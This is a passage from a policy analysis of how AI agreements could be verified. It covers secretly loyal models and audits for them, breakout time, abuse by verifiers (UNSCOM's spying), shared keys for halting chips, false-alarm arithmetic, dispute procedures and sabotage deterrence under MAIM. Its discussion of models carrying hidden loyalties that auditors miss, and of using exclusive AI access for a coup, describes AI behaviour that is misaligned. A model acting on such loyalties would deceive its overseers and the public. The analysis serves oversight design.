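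That seems too confident. The weights and some of the training data and settings would stay in a database that no person could read directly. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, the loyalty was easiest to find in the training data. Outsiders might also see that a company had made a strange choice without learning why. Total transparency would still make a secret loyalty much riskier to attempt, because the culprit could not predict who would examine the records or how.

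It would also help covert projects. AI Futures Project very roughly estimates how much of the progress in algorithms would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% |
| Filtered transparency, in which auditors work inside a secure site and publish redacted reports | 47% |
| Researchers and auditors stay inside the site and cannot communicate with the outside | 14% |

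By these figures, filtering would prevent less than a third of the leaks, mainly because researchers remember what they have seen when they go home. AI Futures Project prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

Protecting the weights would be difficult too. The plan would limit the data leaving a research site to about a megabyte per second. At that rate a terabyte of weights could leave in under 12 days, so the site would need a way to recognise weights disguised as something else. Companies would also lose trade secrets, and if they had to publish every result, they might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour.

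### Verifying the time needed to break a promise

Arms control often avoids the question of intentions by limiting what a state could do if it changed its mind. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its centrifuges and uranium so that it would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. That would give other governments time to respond, so the negotiators did not have to establish whether Iran wanted a bomb.

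The same approach could work for AI, as a simple example shows. A developer with 100,000 H100s promises to use them only to serve customers and not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In January inspectors interview its leaders, read their messages and correctly conclude that they mean it. In March a rival releases a much better model and investors replace the chief executive. The successor starts a forbidden training run, which takes 29 days on those chips. The inspectors return the following January, nine months after the run finished. Better lie detectors would not have helped them, because the leaders they interviewed were telling the truth.

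If the agreement allowed the developer only 10,000 such chips, the same run would take 286 days. If inspectors came every 90 days and governments needed another 90 to respond, governments could stop the run within 180 days, even if it started just after a visit. This works whether or not the developer was sincere in January, provided that inspectors can recognise the run and the developer has no hidden chips.

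The margin would shrink over time. If training methods improved enough to cut the required computation by two-thirds in a year, the developer could train an equally capable model in about 95 days. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds a similar problem when two countries pause AI development but keep adding chips. In its model, a follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After a year of full compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. If the leader needed eight months to detect the violation and respond, it would have four months to spare at first and less than three weeks after a year. After two years, the follower would catch up before the leader could respond. The parties would therefore have to respond faster each year or tighten the limits.

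A state can also leave an agreement openly. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice in their draft treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares notice periods with the time a state far behind might need to catch up by building a frontier data centre. The fastest build so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale would take 12. A state whose chips were already running would not need to build anything, so Scher and colleagues would also require a departing state to give up its large chip clusters before it left. As another option, they mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licences.

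This substitute does little against secret loyalties. Once an army depends on a secretly loyal model, whoever it is loyal to may only need to give an order. The equivalent safeguard is to limit how much any one model or person controls. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

### Experiments with loyal models and old promises

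The next audit experiments should include honest models, so that researchers can measure false accusations. They should also include training data designed to look innocent, and broad loyalties, which nobody has yet shown they can build. Separate teams could receive the finished model, the complete training data, or the data and the developer's internal logs. If teams with the logs caught most of the loyalties that the others missed, governments would have a strong reason to demand logs.

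A company could test methods that rely on people, such as reports and interviews, by asking volunteers to carry out a harmless violation, such as an undeclared training run on a small model. Other employees would know that a test might happen that year, but not when. Repeating the test with groups of 5, 20 and 100 volunteers would show how quickly these methods stop detecting violations as the number of insiders falls.

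Researchers could use old corporate promises to test how well anyone can judge leaders' plans. They would collect promises made at least ten years ago by companies whose internal records later came out in court. One group of experts would read each company's records up to the date of its promise and estimate the chance that the company would keep it for five years. A second group would make the same estimate using only public information. Companies that end up in court are not typical, so the researchers should add some that volunteered their archives. If the experts with private records were no more accurate, a verifier would have little reason to demand such records to predict a developer's conduct, and should concentrate on how quickly the developer could break its word.

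## What would keep the verifier from accumulating power?

A verifier's intentions are as hard to establish as a developer's. Its first director may be honest, but nobody can vouch for the next one, or for the governments that will choose them. The nuclear deal with Iran limited what Iran could do if it changed its mind, and governments could limit a verifier in the same way. There are five powers they would have to worry about:

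| Power | Ordinary use | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of developers' secrets | Inspectors read code and training records to check a declared run | They pass a training method to their own government or to a competitor |
| Ability to halt chips | The verifier stops a forbidden training run | Officials stop a rival's data centres during a trade dispute |
| Veto over who may train | The verifier refuses a run that lacks the agreed safeguards | Officials approve their friends' runs and delay everyone else's |
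| Privileged access to the strongest models | Testers measure dangerous abilities before release | They use a model to break into computers before anyone else has one as good for defence |
| A remit that grows | Members lower a compute limit as training methods improve | The verifier ends up overseeing what ordinary people do with AI |

Someone who holds several of these powers may never have to use them openly. An official who knows a company's secrets and can delay its next training run can get favours from it just by asking.

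### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its staff and equipment. From 1993 it installed cameras, eventually at more than 300 sites, and inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations.

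Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and hid antennas inside. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which aircraft and satellites could rarely intercept. The intercepted messages did not help UNSCOM, and one inspector said the UN had no interest in the troop rotations of an Iraqi army corps. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation so that headquarters staff would not interfere, but did not tell the Swedish chairman or his Australian successor.

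American officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms control. They went ahead because they thought discovery unlikely and the information valuable, and did not want to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials. The Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekeus, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians were always taking the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

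UNSCOM's leaders did know about a second operation, which intercepted the radio messages Iraq used to coordinate hiding its weapons. The United States passed on what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes newspaper reports that this information helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. Officials replied that Iraq was to blame, because the same security services guarded both the weapons and Saddam Hussein.

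This second case is more worrying for AI because each step was defensible. UNSCOM needed help to find concealed weapons, and the country that helped could not avoid learning other things. A government that helped an AI agency look for hidden data centres would likewise learn their locations, which it could use to target missiles.

Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, so the spying did not end the inspections, but it made UNSCOM very hard to revive. The Security Council replaced it in December 1999 with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* records that Iraq worked on prohibited missiles while the inspectors were away.

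### Independent staff and limited equipment

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended changes that would make such spying harder. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the panel wanted the inspectors to be UN employees wherever possible. According to the British Iraq Inquiry, it also wanted intelligence to flow "one-way only", from governments to the inspectors. Under the Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284*, UNMOVIC's staff were international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids from taking instructions from any government. UNMOVIC also bought most of its own equipment.

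Independence made UNMOVIC harder to staff. Governments had lent UNSCOM some of their best specialists, and its first team was in Iraq within two months. UNMOVIC had to recruit and train its own people, and few people anywhere had experience making chemical or biological weapons. An AI agency would have a similar problem, because most of the people who have trained a frontier model work for a few American and Chinese companies. UNMOVIC inspected Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, which is too short to show whether its staff would have stayed independent.

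Rotating inspectors makes it harder for a developer to befriend or bribe them, but it also wastes experience. UNSCOM often could not get the same people back for a second visit, and the newcomers spent much of their time learning about the sites. UNMOVIC meant to rotate staff between fieldwork and analysis, but it had so few experienced people that the two departments competed for them.

For AI, rotation also spreads secrets. If an agency kept 20 inspectors at a developer and replaced them every two years, 100 people would have seen the developer's work after ten years. It would be better to rotate the staff who negotiate with the developer's managers and keep the few who see its code for longer.

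Equipment that can return only "pass" or "fail", such as Cankaya's sealed room, limits what anyone can steal. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published designs for monitoring devices. The devices would also stay disconnected from the internet, partly so that the verifier could not send a sabotage command to many at once.

Letting the inspected party take such devices apart is less reassuring if Gellman was right, because the Iraqis had the relay stations in their hands and apparently missed the antennas. UNSCOM's technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals when American spy planes flew over, but could not identify the source. An AI verifier could require staff to switch off any device that sends an unexplained signal until someone explains the signal. A cheat might then fake such signals to blind the verifier, so the verifier would need a second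 device to take over.

Even a one-word test result can give the verifier valuable information. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier that secretly tests whether a rival's military AI recognises a certain camouflage pattern. If the AI does not, the verifier's army knows how to hide its tanks. Neutral experts could check the tests for such tricks. The verifier could also publish its methods and the purpose of each test, while keeping the exact questions secret. To test for camouflage recognition secretly, it would then have to publish a false purpose for the test.

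### Evaluators who work for the president

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that government evaluators have less reason to look for some faults than for others. The American executive branch would suffer if its models secretly favoured a company or a foreign power, so its testing centre and intelligence agencies have strong reason to search for such loyalties. They have no such reason to search for loyalty to the president or another senior official. Yet every public body now able to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch.

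The executive also has many ways to reward or punish AI companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. Other departments grant export licences for chips, enforce competition law and decide which products agencies may buy. An official could therefore get a loyal model without asking for one, because a company that wants quick approval can guess what its evaluator would like, as firms in other regulated industries do.

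The precedent FAI cites is the pressure that President Biden's White House put on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation, while officials publicly discussed changing the companies' legal liability. Two lower courts found that the pressure was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court overturned their rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

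That pressure concerned posts whose removal anyone could see, and FAI cites no case of an official asking for a secretly loyal model. But its argument doesn't depend on such a case, because an honest, competent evaluator might still never run a test that could embarrass their boss.

FAI wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, or to a new body with similar independence. The evaluator would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones, and would report to Congress and publish what it could. In another version of the article, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995.

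The fate of that office also shows that Congress can close an evaluator it has created. When the president's party controls both chambers, Congress may not want to know what an evaluator finds either. The Government Accountability Office has some protection because its head serves a 15-year term, but it would still need full access to the models. FAI points to an experiment in which the auditors who found a model's hidden objective had its weights and training data, while a team that could only question the model failed to find it.

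In the meantime, FAI wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models, so that shutting evaluators out later would attract attention. It expects companies to welcome this, because they could then tell an official who asked for a hidden loyalty that nobody could insert one undetected. Current audits miss too many hidden loyalties to support that claim, but an official might still hesitate to ask for one that could later be discovered.

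### Early access to the strongest models

An evaluator may have a powerful model weeks before the public does. Forethought considers exclusive access to very capable AI one of three main ways a small group could stage a coup. AI could supply the strategists, hackers and weapons designers that the group would otherwise have to recruit. Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to the strongest systems and building up technical staff in both the executive and the legislature.

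Limiting how many chips the verifier has would help. Forethought thinks AI companies could be running millions of copies of expert-level AI by 2030, and a verifier that could run only a few dozen would pose much less of a threat. But even with few chips, a test could produce an answer valuable enough to steal. If it revealed an unknown flaw in a bank's software, for example, a dishonest tester could quickly sell that information. The verifier could require two people to be present at such tests, record every question and answer, and report any flaw to the software's owner within days.

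These rules would make testing slower and less inventive, and letting several groups test the model would give more people a chance to misuse it. The risk seems worth taking. A thief could do harm by exploiting a flaw the testers had found, but a group would need long and exclusive access to the model to overpower everyone else, and these rules make such access harder to get.

### Who can stop the chips

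Keeping enforcement separate from inspection, as Baker and colleagues do, would limit the harm a corrupt verifier could cause. Anyone who took over a body that only inspects could produce false reports, but would still have to persuade someone else to act on them.

The separation between verification and enforcement can be weaker than it looks. In Belfield's plan, the agency would not enforce anything itself, but its findings would determine which states could buy advanced chips. Some proposed chips would remove the separation completely because they would not run without a current licence. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which the inspected state's own computers issue the licences and the verifier monitors every one. The verifier would know which chips were running but could not switch them off.

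Harack and colleagues compare three options for who controls the licensing system. If the inspected party controls it, that party can leave the agreement with all its chips working. If the verifier controls it, the inspected party would lose a lot by leaving, but the verifier has power over that party's economy. The third option is to spread control among several parties.

Cryptographers can split a secret key into n shares so that any k of them are enough to issue a command. Suppose five countries each hold one share of the key that halts a data centre. To see what k does, assume that each country has a 10% chance of joining an unjustified halt. Assume also that each has a 20% chance of failing to join a justified one, because it refuses, decides too late or has lost its share. If they act independently, the results are:

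| Shares needed to halt | Chance that an unjustified halt succeeds | Chance that a justified halt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

If both kinds of request came equally often and both kinds of mistake did equal harm, requiring three shares would be best. Two would be better if a missed halt did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a wrongful one. Four would be better only if a wrongful halt did more than about 25 times as much harm as a missed one. The input percentages are invented, but with other percentages too, each extra share required reduces abuse and makes it more likely that nobody can act in time.

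Even experts can misjudge which of these risks is greater. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election in which all three trustees had to use their keys to decrypt the result. heise online's *WTF* explains that the association had considered collusion a much greater danger than locking itself out. One trustee then lost his key, and nobody could read the votes. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association decided to rerun the election so that any two of the three keys could decrypt the result.

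The table's figures also depend on each country deciding independently. Suppose three of the five are close allies that always vote together. If three shares are needed, the allies alone decide, so the chance of a wrongful halt rises from 0.9% to 10%, and the chance that a justified halt is blocked rises from 5.8% to 20%. Requiring a fourth share would lower the chance of a wrongful halt to 1.9% and raise the chance of a blocked one only to 23%. The agreement should therefore require more shares than any alliance can supply alone.

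It should also not need the signature of the country whose chips are at stake. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, either the United States or China could block action against itself, though together they could act against any other country.

The effect of k is reversed for chips that stop unless their licences are renewed. If all five countries have to sign each renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by not signing. Harack and colleagues add that destroying one of the five sites that store the keys would prevent all future licences. A rule that protects chips from a wrongful halt command can therefore leave them very exposed if it is applied to licences.

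An agreement could reduce the conflict by splitting the halt into two stages. Any two countries could stop a data centre for three days, but extending the halt would take four countries. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, a mistaken three-day halt of 100,000 H100s would cost about $14 million in lost chip time, and the agreement could require the countries that ordered it to pay. It would also have to forbid the same two countries from ordering another halt on the fourth day. If hospitals or power stations relied on the chips, even three days could be too long, so the operator would need permission to keep running the work they depend on.

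### A veto over who may train

American road haulage shows how companies can capture a licensing system. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to stop railways from abusing their customers, and gave it authority over lorries in 1935. A new haulage company had to show that the public needed its service, and existing companies could object. Permits became so valuable that companies bought and sold them. After Congress removed most of these barriers in 1980, the number of licensed hauliers more than doubled in ten years.

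The same could happen with an AI licence. Large developers could lobby for tests that only they could afford, and could supply most of the experts who write them. The verifier would still look strict because it would turn applicants away.

Published criteria would help, since a rejected company could compare its application with ones that succeeded. A deadline would also help, with automatic approval if the verifier missed it. But automatic approval is dangerous if a model might cause a catastrophe, and an overworked verifier would be the most likely to miss deadlines. For the largest training runs, sending overdue applications to a judge might be safer.

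Courts are a good safeguard only if they act quickly. If a developer had 100,000 H100 chips sitting idle, a 60-day delay would cost it nearly $290 million at $2 per chip per hour. Most companies would rather please the verifier than wait a year for a ruling. A special court could hear cases within days and examine trade secrets in private, but its judges would need technical advisers who did not work for the verifier.

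### A remit that grows

Many UNSCOM inspectors and Security Council members expected the commission to finish in about a year, but it lasted more than seven. UNMOVIC blames some of the trouble on the original mandate, which was so vague that the inspectors and Iraq could each read it their own way. The mandate let inspectors go anywhere at any time but also required them to respect Iraq's sovereignty. Iraq complained that whatever it did, the inspectors would want more. Iraq had lied to them for years, so they had good reason to keep asking, but it also had no way to prove it had nothing left to hide.

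UNMOVIC recommends a specific mandate that governments can adjust as circumstances change. For AI, the mandate could state how much evidence is enough. For example, three thousand clean random checks in a quarter might close the inquiry into a data centre until the next quarter, unless new evidence appeared. The mandate could also set a high threshold for what the verifier may examine. Baker and colleagues suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of high-end chips might be practical.

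A narrow scope is hard to maintain when the technology keeps changing. As compute requirements fall, a verifier has to keep lowering its limit to prevent the same models, which brings many more organisations under it. Members should have to vote on each reduction, even if the reason for it is sound, because otherwise the verifier would be deciding how many organisations it has power over.

The US government's power to collect telephone records outgrew its purpose, even though a court supervised it and the law behind it had an expiry date. In 2001 Congress made it easier for the FBI to obtain business records for terrorism investigations. By 2006 a secret court, which heard only the government's side, had agreed that the law covered the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress renewed the law several times, although many members did not know how the court had interpreted it. Edward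 Snowden, a government contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. A federal oversight board then found no terrorism investigation in which the programme had clearly changed the outcome. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

The expiry date did little good while the legislators were uninformed. An agreement could therefore require the verifier to report how it has used each power before members vote to renew that power. The secret court failed partly because nobody argued against the government, so a court that oversees a verifier should hear from a lawyer for the inspected party or the public. The law should also state who may sue. The Supreme Court ruled against the social media plaintiffs because they had no standing, and in 2013 it dismissed a challenge to another surveillance law because the plaintiffs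 could not prove that anyone had spied on them.

Expiry dates can also end checks that still work. The missile inspections at Votkinsk and in Utah, for example, expired years before the dispute in which they might have been useful. An agreement could therefore set expiry dates only for the verifier's most intrusive powers, such as halting chips or reading inference traffic, which would lapse after two or three years unless members renewed them. Chip counts and routine visits could continue until members voted to end them.

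### Verifiers that watch each other

Several verifiers could expose each other's abuses, but only if they were willing to. According to Gellman, an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions and guessed that Americans were spying from the UN's headquarters there. The British intercepted the agent's report and asked the US National Security Agency to explain. The agency did not explain, and the public didn't learn of the operation for two more years. Iran and Britain both had evidence, but neither had a duty to give it to the UN. An agreement could require any government that found signs of espionage in the verifier's equipment to tell all members.

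Having more verifiers also creates more places where secrets could leak. If each of three verifiers had a 2% chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6%. Having a second body check a sample of the first one's work would expose fewer secrets than having every body inspect everything.

The four positions differ in who could abuse the verifier and who could stop them:

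| Position | Likeliest abuse | Main restraint | Where the restraint is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One international agency | Powerful members use it to spy on others or put pressure on them | Its own staff, shared keys and separate judges | Powerful members can block action against themselves |
| Rivals checking each other | Both ignore what the other does to its own citizens or to smaller countries | Fear of retaliation | Nobody else may inspect |
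| National regulators and several auditors | The government overlooks models loyal to itself or favours certain companies | Courts, the legislature and competing auditors | The government can put pressure on all of them |
| No powerful verifier | Governments and companies misuse AI without anyone noticing | There is no new institution to take over | Nobody has a duty to look |

A central agency seems most dangerous to smaller states. Iraq had lost a war and could not retaliate when other countries used the inspectors against it, but the United States or China could expel an agency's inspectors and keep training AI systems. Rivals restrain each other better because each has something the other wants to protect, but they do little to protect everyone else.

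Independent auditors add less new power than any other checker, because they can publish reports but cannot halt chips. A national regulator that licenses training runs could easily be more dangerous than an international agency that only counted chips and received fixed verdicts. Governments should therefore decide which powers the task requires before deciding who should hold them. The powers to halt chips and approve training runs need the strongest safeguards, and a verifier with neither power could still meet all four of Baker and colleagues' subgoals.

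Having no verifier would avoid all these abuses, but it would not reduce the power that others already hold. The executive branch would still have its contracts, export licences and classified evaluations, and companies would still have sole access to the strongest models.

### What would settle the ranking

FAI's argument is fairly easy to test. Organisers could prepare 40 models: ten secretly loyal to the president, ten to a company's chief executive, ten to a foreign government, and ten honest. An executive agency, a team working for Congress and a nonprofit would each examine all 40 and write a report. If the executive agency did about as well as the others on most models but reported far fewer of those loyal to the president, that would strongly support FAI's argument. Equal results would be weaker evidence against it, because officials who knew they were in an experiment would have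 little to fear from reporting an awkward finding. Auditors could then check which tests the agency ran in its real work.

Governments could rehearse halt decisions before anyone built the equipment. Officials from several countries would receive realistic case files at unexpected times and have a few hours to sign or refuse. Some halts would be justified, and others would only benefit the official's own country. The exercise would measure the two percentages assumed above and how often allies voted together. If a group approved none of 60 unjustified halts, its true rate of approving them would probably be below 5%. If allies nearly always voted together, shared keys would add little protection, and the case for one agency would be weaker.

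In another test, an intelligence service could try to hide a transmitter in monitoring equipment while the inspected party and the verifier's own engineers looked for it. Repeated trials would show whether simple, published designs prevent such tampering, which apparently happened in Iraq.

Historians could compare existing inspectorates and regulators to see which safeguards went with fewer abuses. The comparison should rely mostly on bodies whose archives are now open, because a verifier with a clean recent record might have hidden its abuses. The spying through UNSCOM's relays, for example, stayed secret for about three years and came out only because officials talked to a reporter.

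## How certain must a finding be, and what follows from it?

The test-ban talks stalled in early 1963 because the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Time's *world test ban chronology* records that Washington had suggested 20 inspections in 1960, and that Moscow withdrew its offer for a while in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

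No scientist could have settled the matter. Suppose there were 100 unexplained tremors a year, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose which to visit at random. Three visits would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 53% chance. Seismologists could help with such estimates, but President Kennedy would still have to judge whether a 27% risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, and Khrushchev would have to judge how much spying he could tolerate. Kennedy's officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

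The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made the American demand look unwarranted, but the US government maintained that the Soviet Union could still conceal underground tests below five kilotons. Both views could be correct, because the disagreement was partly about whether such small tests mattered.

On 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections. The US State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that they then proposed, as a first step, a ban on tests in three environments, which needed no inspections. The treaty covered the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for decades.

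### What an alarm is worth

AI inspectors would face the same choice about how much doubt to accept, and most of their alarms might be false. Suppose they monitor 10,000 sites, of which 1% break the rules. Their test catches 95% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. It flags 95 of the 100 violators and 495 of the 9,900 compliant sites, so only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. A clean result is much more reliable, since only five of the 9,410 sites that pass are violators.

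How far an alarm can be trusted depends as much on the share of sites breaking the rules as on the quality of the test. If 10% of sites broke the rules, 68% of alarms would point to real violations. If 0.1% did, only 2% would with the same test. Nobody would know the true share, so an American official who expected widespread Chinese cheating and a Chinese official who expected none could both reason correctly from the same alarm and reach opposite conclusions.

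A follow-up inspection can resolve much of this doubt. If inspectors gave every flagged site a second test that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 90 violators and 25 honest sites would fail both, so 78% of the accusations would be right. A third such test would raise this to about 99%, but 14 of the 100 violators would escape, up from five after the first test.

The tests' mistakes have to be unrelated, so the second test should be of a different kind. A climate simulation that used power much as a training run does might set off a power meter every time. Measuring its power again would add nothing, but repeating a sample of the calculations could show that the simulation was harmless.

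How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what it plans to do. Let C be the harm of acting against an innocent party and L the harm of ignoring a real violation. If acting would prevent L, then acting makes sense when the probability of a violation is above C/(C + L). A request for records might do a hundredth as much harm as a missed violation, so it would be worth making at a probability above about 1%. A penalty that did as much harm to an innocent party as a missed violation would require a probability above 50%, and an attack that did 19 times as much harm would require one above 95%. An alarm that is right 16% of the time would therefore justify a request for records but not a penalty or an attack.

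### From a question to a penalty

Baker and colleagues recommend a similar progression for ambiguous findings. The verifier would first ask for clarification, preferably through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the verifier would examine the suspicious site more closely, for example by checking more of its chips or interviewing more of its staff. The inspected party would lose time and money to these extra checks, so it has a reason to keep good records.

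If doubts remained, the two sides could agree to let the tests reveal more than usual, or let people read declarations that only automated programs had examined. The developer's own employees would read them first, and the verifier's staff would do so only if that didn't resolve the doubts. These steps would expose some of the developer's secrets, so even an innocent developer might refuse. Baker and colleagues note that the rules could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would stop a cheat from refusing without consequence, but it would also let a dishonest verifier demand secrets by raising false alarms.

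In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that some or all of the party's data centres shut down during the investigation. That would stop any violation on declared chips but would not affect a hidden site, and the economic cost would be high.

Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a state cannot escape punishment for a large violation by dividing it into several doubtful ones. Suppose a verifier has five unrelated findings, each with a 30% chance of being a real violation. None would justify a full penalty by itself, but there is an 83% chance that at least one is real. However, a large, honest operator also accumulates alarms. With 100 sites and a false alarm rate of 5% per site, it would have about five in every round of tests. Any partial penalty should therefore depend on how far a party exceeds the number of alarms expected from an honest operator of the same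 size.

A dispute over even a clear finding can take years to settle. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989, even though the two countries had a permanent commission for such disputes. The United States could wait because the radar was unfinished and easy to see. A forbidden training run might end before a similar commission could resolve the dispute.

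### The missing procedure in Plan A

Under Plan A, the United States and China would monitor each other's data centres and could destroy each other's chips, but the plan has no such sequence of steps. The critic whose privacy objections AI Futures Project answered also complained that the plan explains how each country could cripple the other's economy but not how they would try to settle a disagreement first.

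In the plan's example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the technique because they approve models by studying them before release, and a model that keeps learning could change afterwards. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine. The two presidents bargain, yell and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic asks whether the plan is to have regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

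AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. They thought that even a deal that left governments to work things out case by case would be significantly better than no deal. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make countries less likely to sign, because the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain, while the power to wreck each other's economies would be definite from the first day.

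The reply is reasonable as a comparison with the present, since no procedure exists now either. But Plan A needs one more than the present arrangement does, because under the deal a dispute over a training method could put every data centre at risk. The critic did not propose a procedure, and suspected that Beijing would reject any that Washington accepted.

### Votes, councils, arbitrators and fixed penalties

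Existing treaties and organisations use several procedures that an AI agreement could borrow:

| Procedure | Who decides | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | The members | Changing the rules when there are many members | Two members can only agree or tie, and neither power wants a third country to break the tie |
| Referral to a council | A few governments, after reading the inspectors' report | Serious violations by weaker states | A powerful member can veto action against itself |
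| Arbitration | Independent experts applying a written rule | Disputes about facts, such as the size of a training run | It has little to offer when no rule covers a new technique |
| Graduated penalties | Nobody, once the facts are clear, because the agreement fixes the penalty beforehand | Common, fairly small breaches | A fixed penalty may not deter someone who expects a decisive advantage |

Requiring everyone's consent would avoid ties but let one country block any decision. In 1996 a single state could indefinitely block the text of a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Australia got around this by taking the text to the UN General Assembly, as the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recounts. This worked because most countries supported the text. The same move would be much less useful against the United States or China, since an AI agreement could hardly go ahead without them.

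The critic's preferred example is the World Trade Organization, whose panels can rule for a weak country against a strong one. They can also authorise the winner to impose trade restrictions in proportion to its losses, which can keep a dispute over steel from becoming a general trade war. But the United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, so since December 2019 a country that loses has been able to appeal to a body that cannot hear the case. Arbitration between the two leading AI powers would depend on both continuing to appoint arbitrators.

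The lower the chance of detection, the larger the penalty needed to deter a violation. Suppose a violation is worth G, the verifier has a probability d of catching it, and a violator who is caught gains nothing and suffers a penalty P. The violator comes out ahead on average if (1 − d)G is greater than dP. The penalty therefore has to exceed the gain if the chance of detection is 50%, and four times the gain if the chance is 20%. A suspension of chip deliveries might deter an operator from hiding a small cluster, but no realistic penalty would deter a government that expected to dominate the world if it succeeded.

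These procedures would probably work better together. A standing panel of experts could settle the facts within days, and small breaches would then bring fixed penalties. The two presidents would still have to deal with major violations and new techniques, but they would argue less often and start from facts both had agreed to accept. War on the Rocks similarly recommends that the parties agree in advance on which breaches are significant and what follows from them.

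### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States and China already deter each other without a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their view, if one country seemed about to gain sole control of superintelligence, or to build it and lose control, the other would disable the project. Knowing this, neither would make the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM a state would attack first.

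A state would escalate its attacks in steps, starting with spying and then moving to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Next would come open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want both countries to know these steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities. They doubt that a country could protect its project by putting it underground, because construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

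Hendrycks and colleagues regard a treaty without the threat of force as ineffective, but their own strategy also needs verification, because a state that could not tell a superintelligence project from an ordinary commercial data centre might attack the wrong one. They suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, eventually carried out by AI inspectors that do not reveal secrets.

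Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that either country can see the other's AI progress well enough. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with a model that had cost much less than its American rivals. Spies might also miss a breakthrough because it came too fast for them to report or happened at a laboratory they were not watching. Spying can itself raise tensions, because the information used to monitor a rival also helps a country catch up.

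A false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, wrongly concludes that China is racing to superintelligence, and sabotages it. Missing a real race would leave China with superintelligence and no rival able to respond. Each government might also strike early because it feared the other was about to.

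The false alarms in the example above support Arnold. If a country sabotaged every site that failed the first test, 84% of its targets would be innocent. Covert sabotage could also lead to mistaken retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which gives saboteurs cover. But the owner of a run that failed by accident might then suspect sabotage and retaliate.

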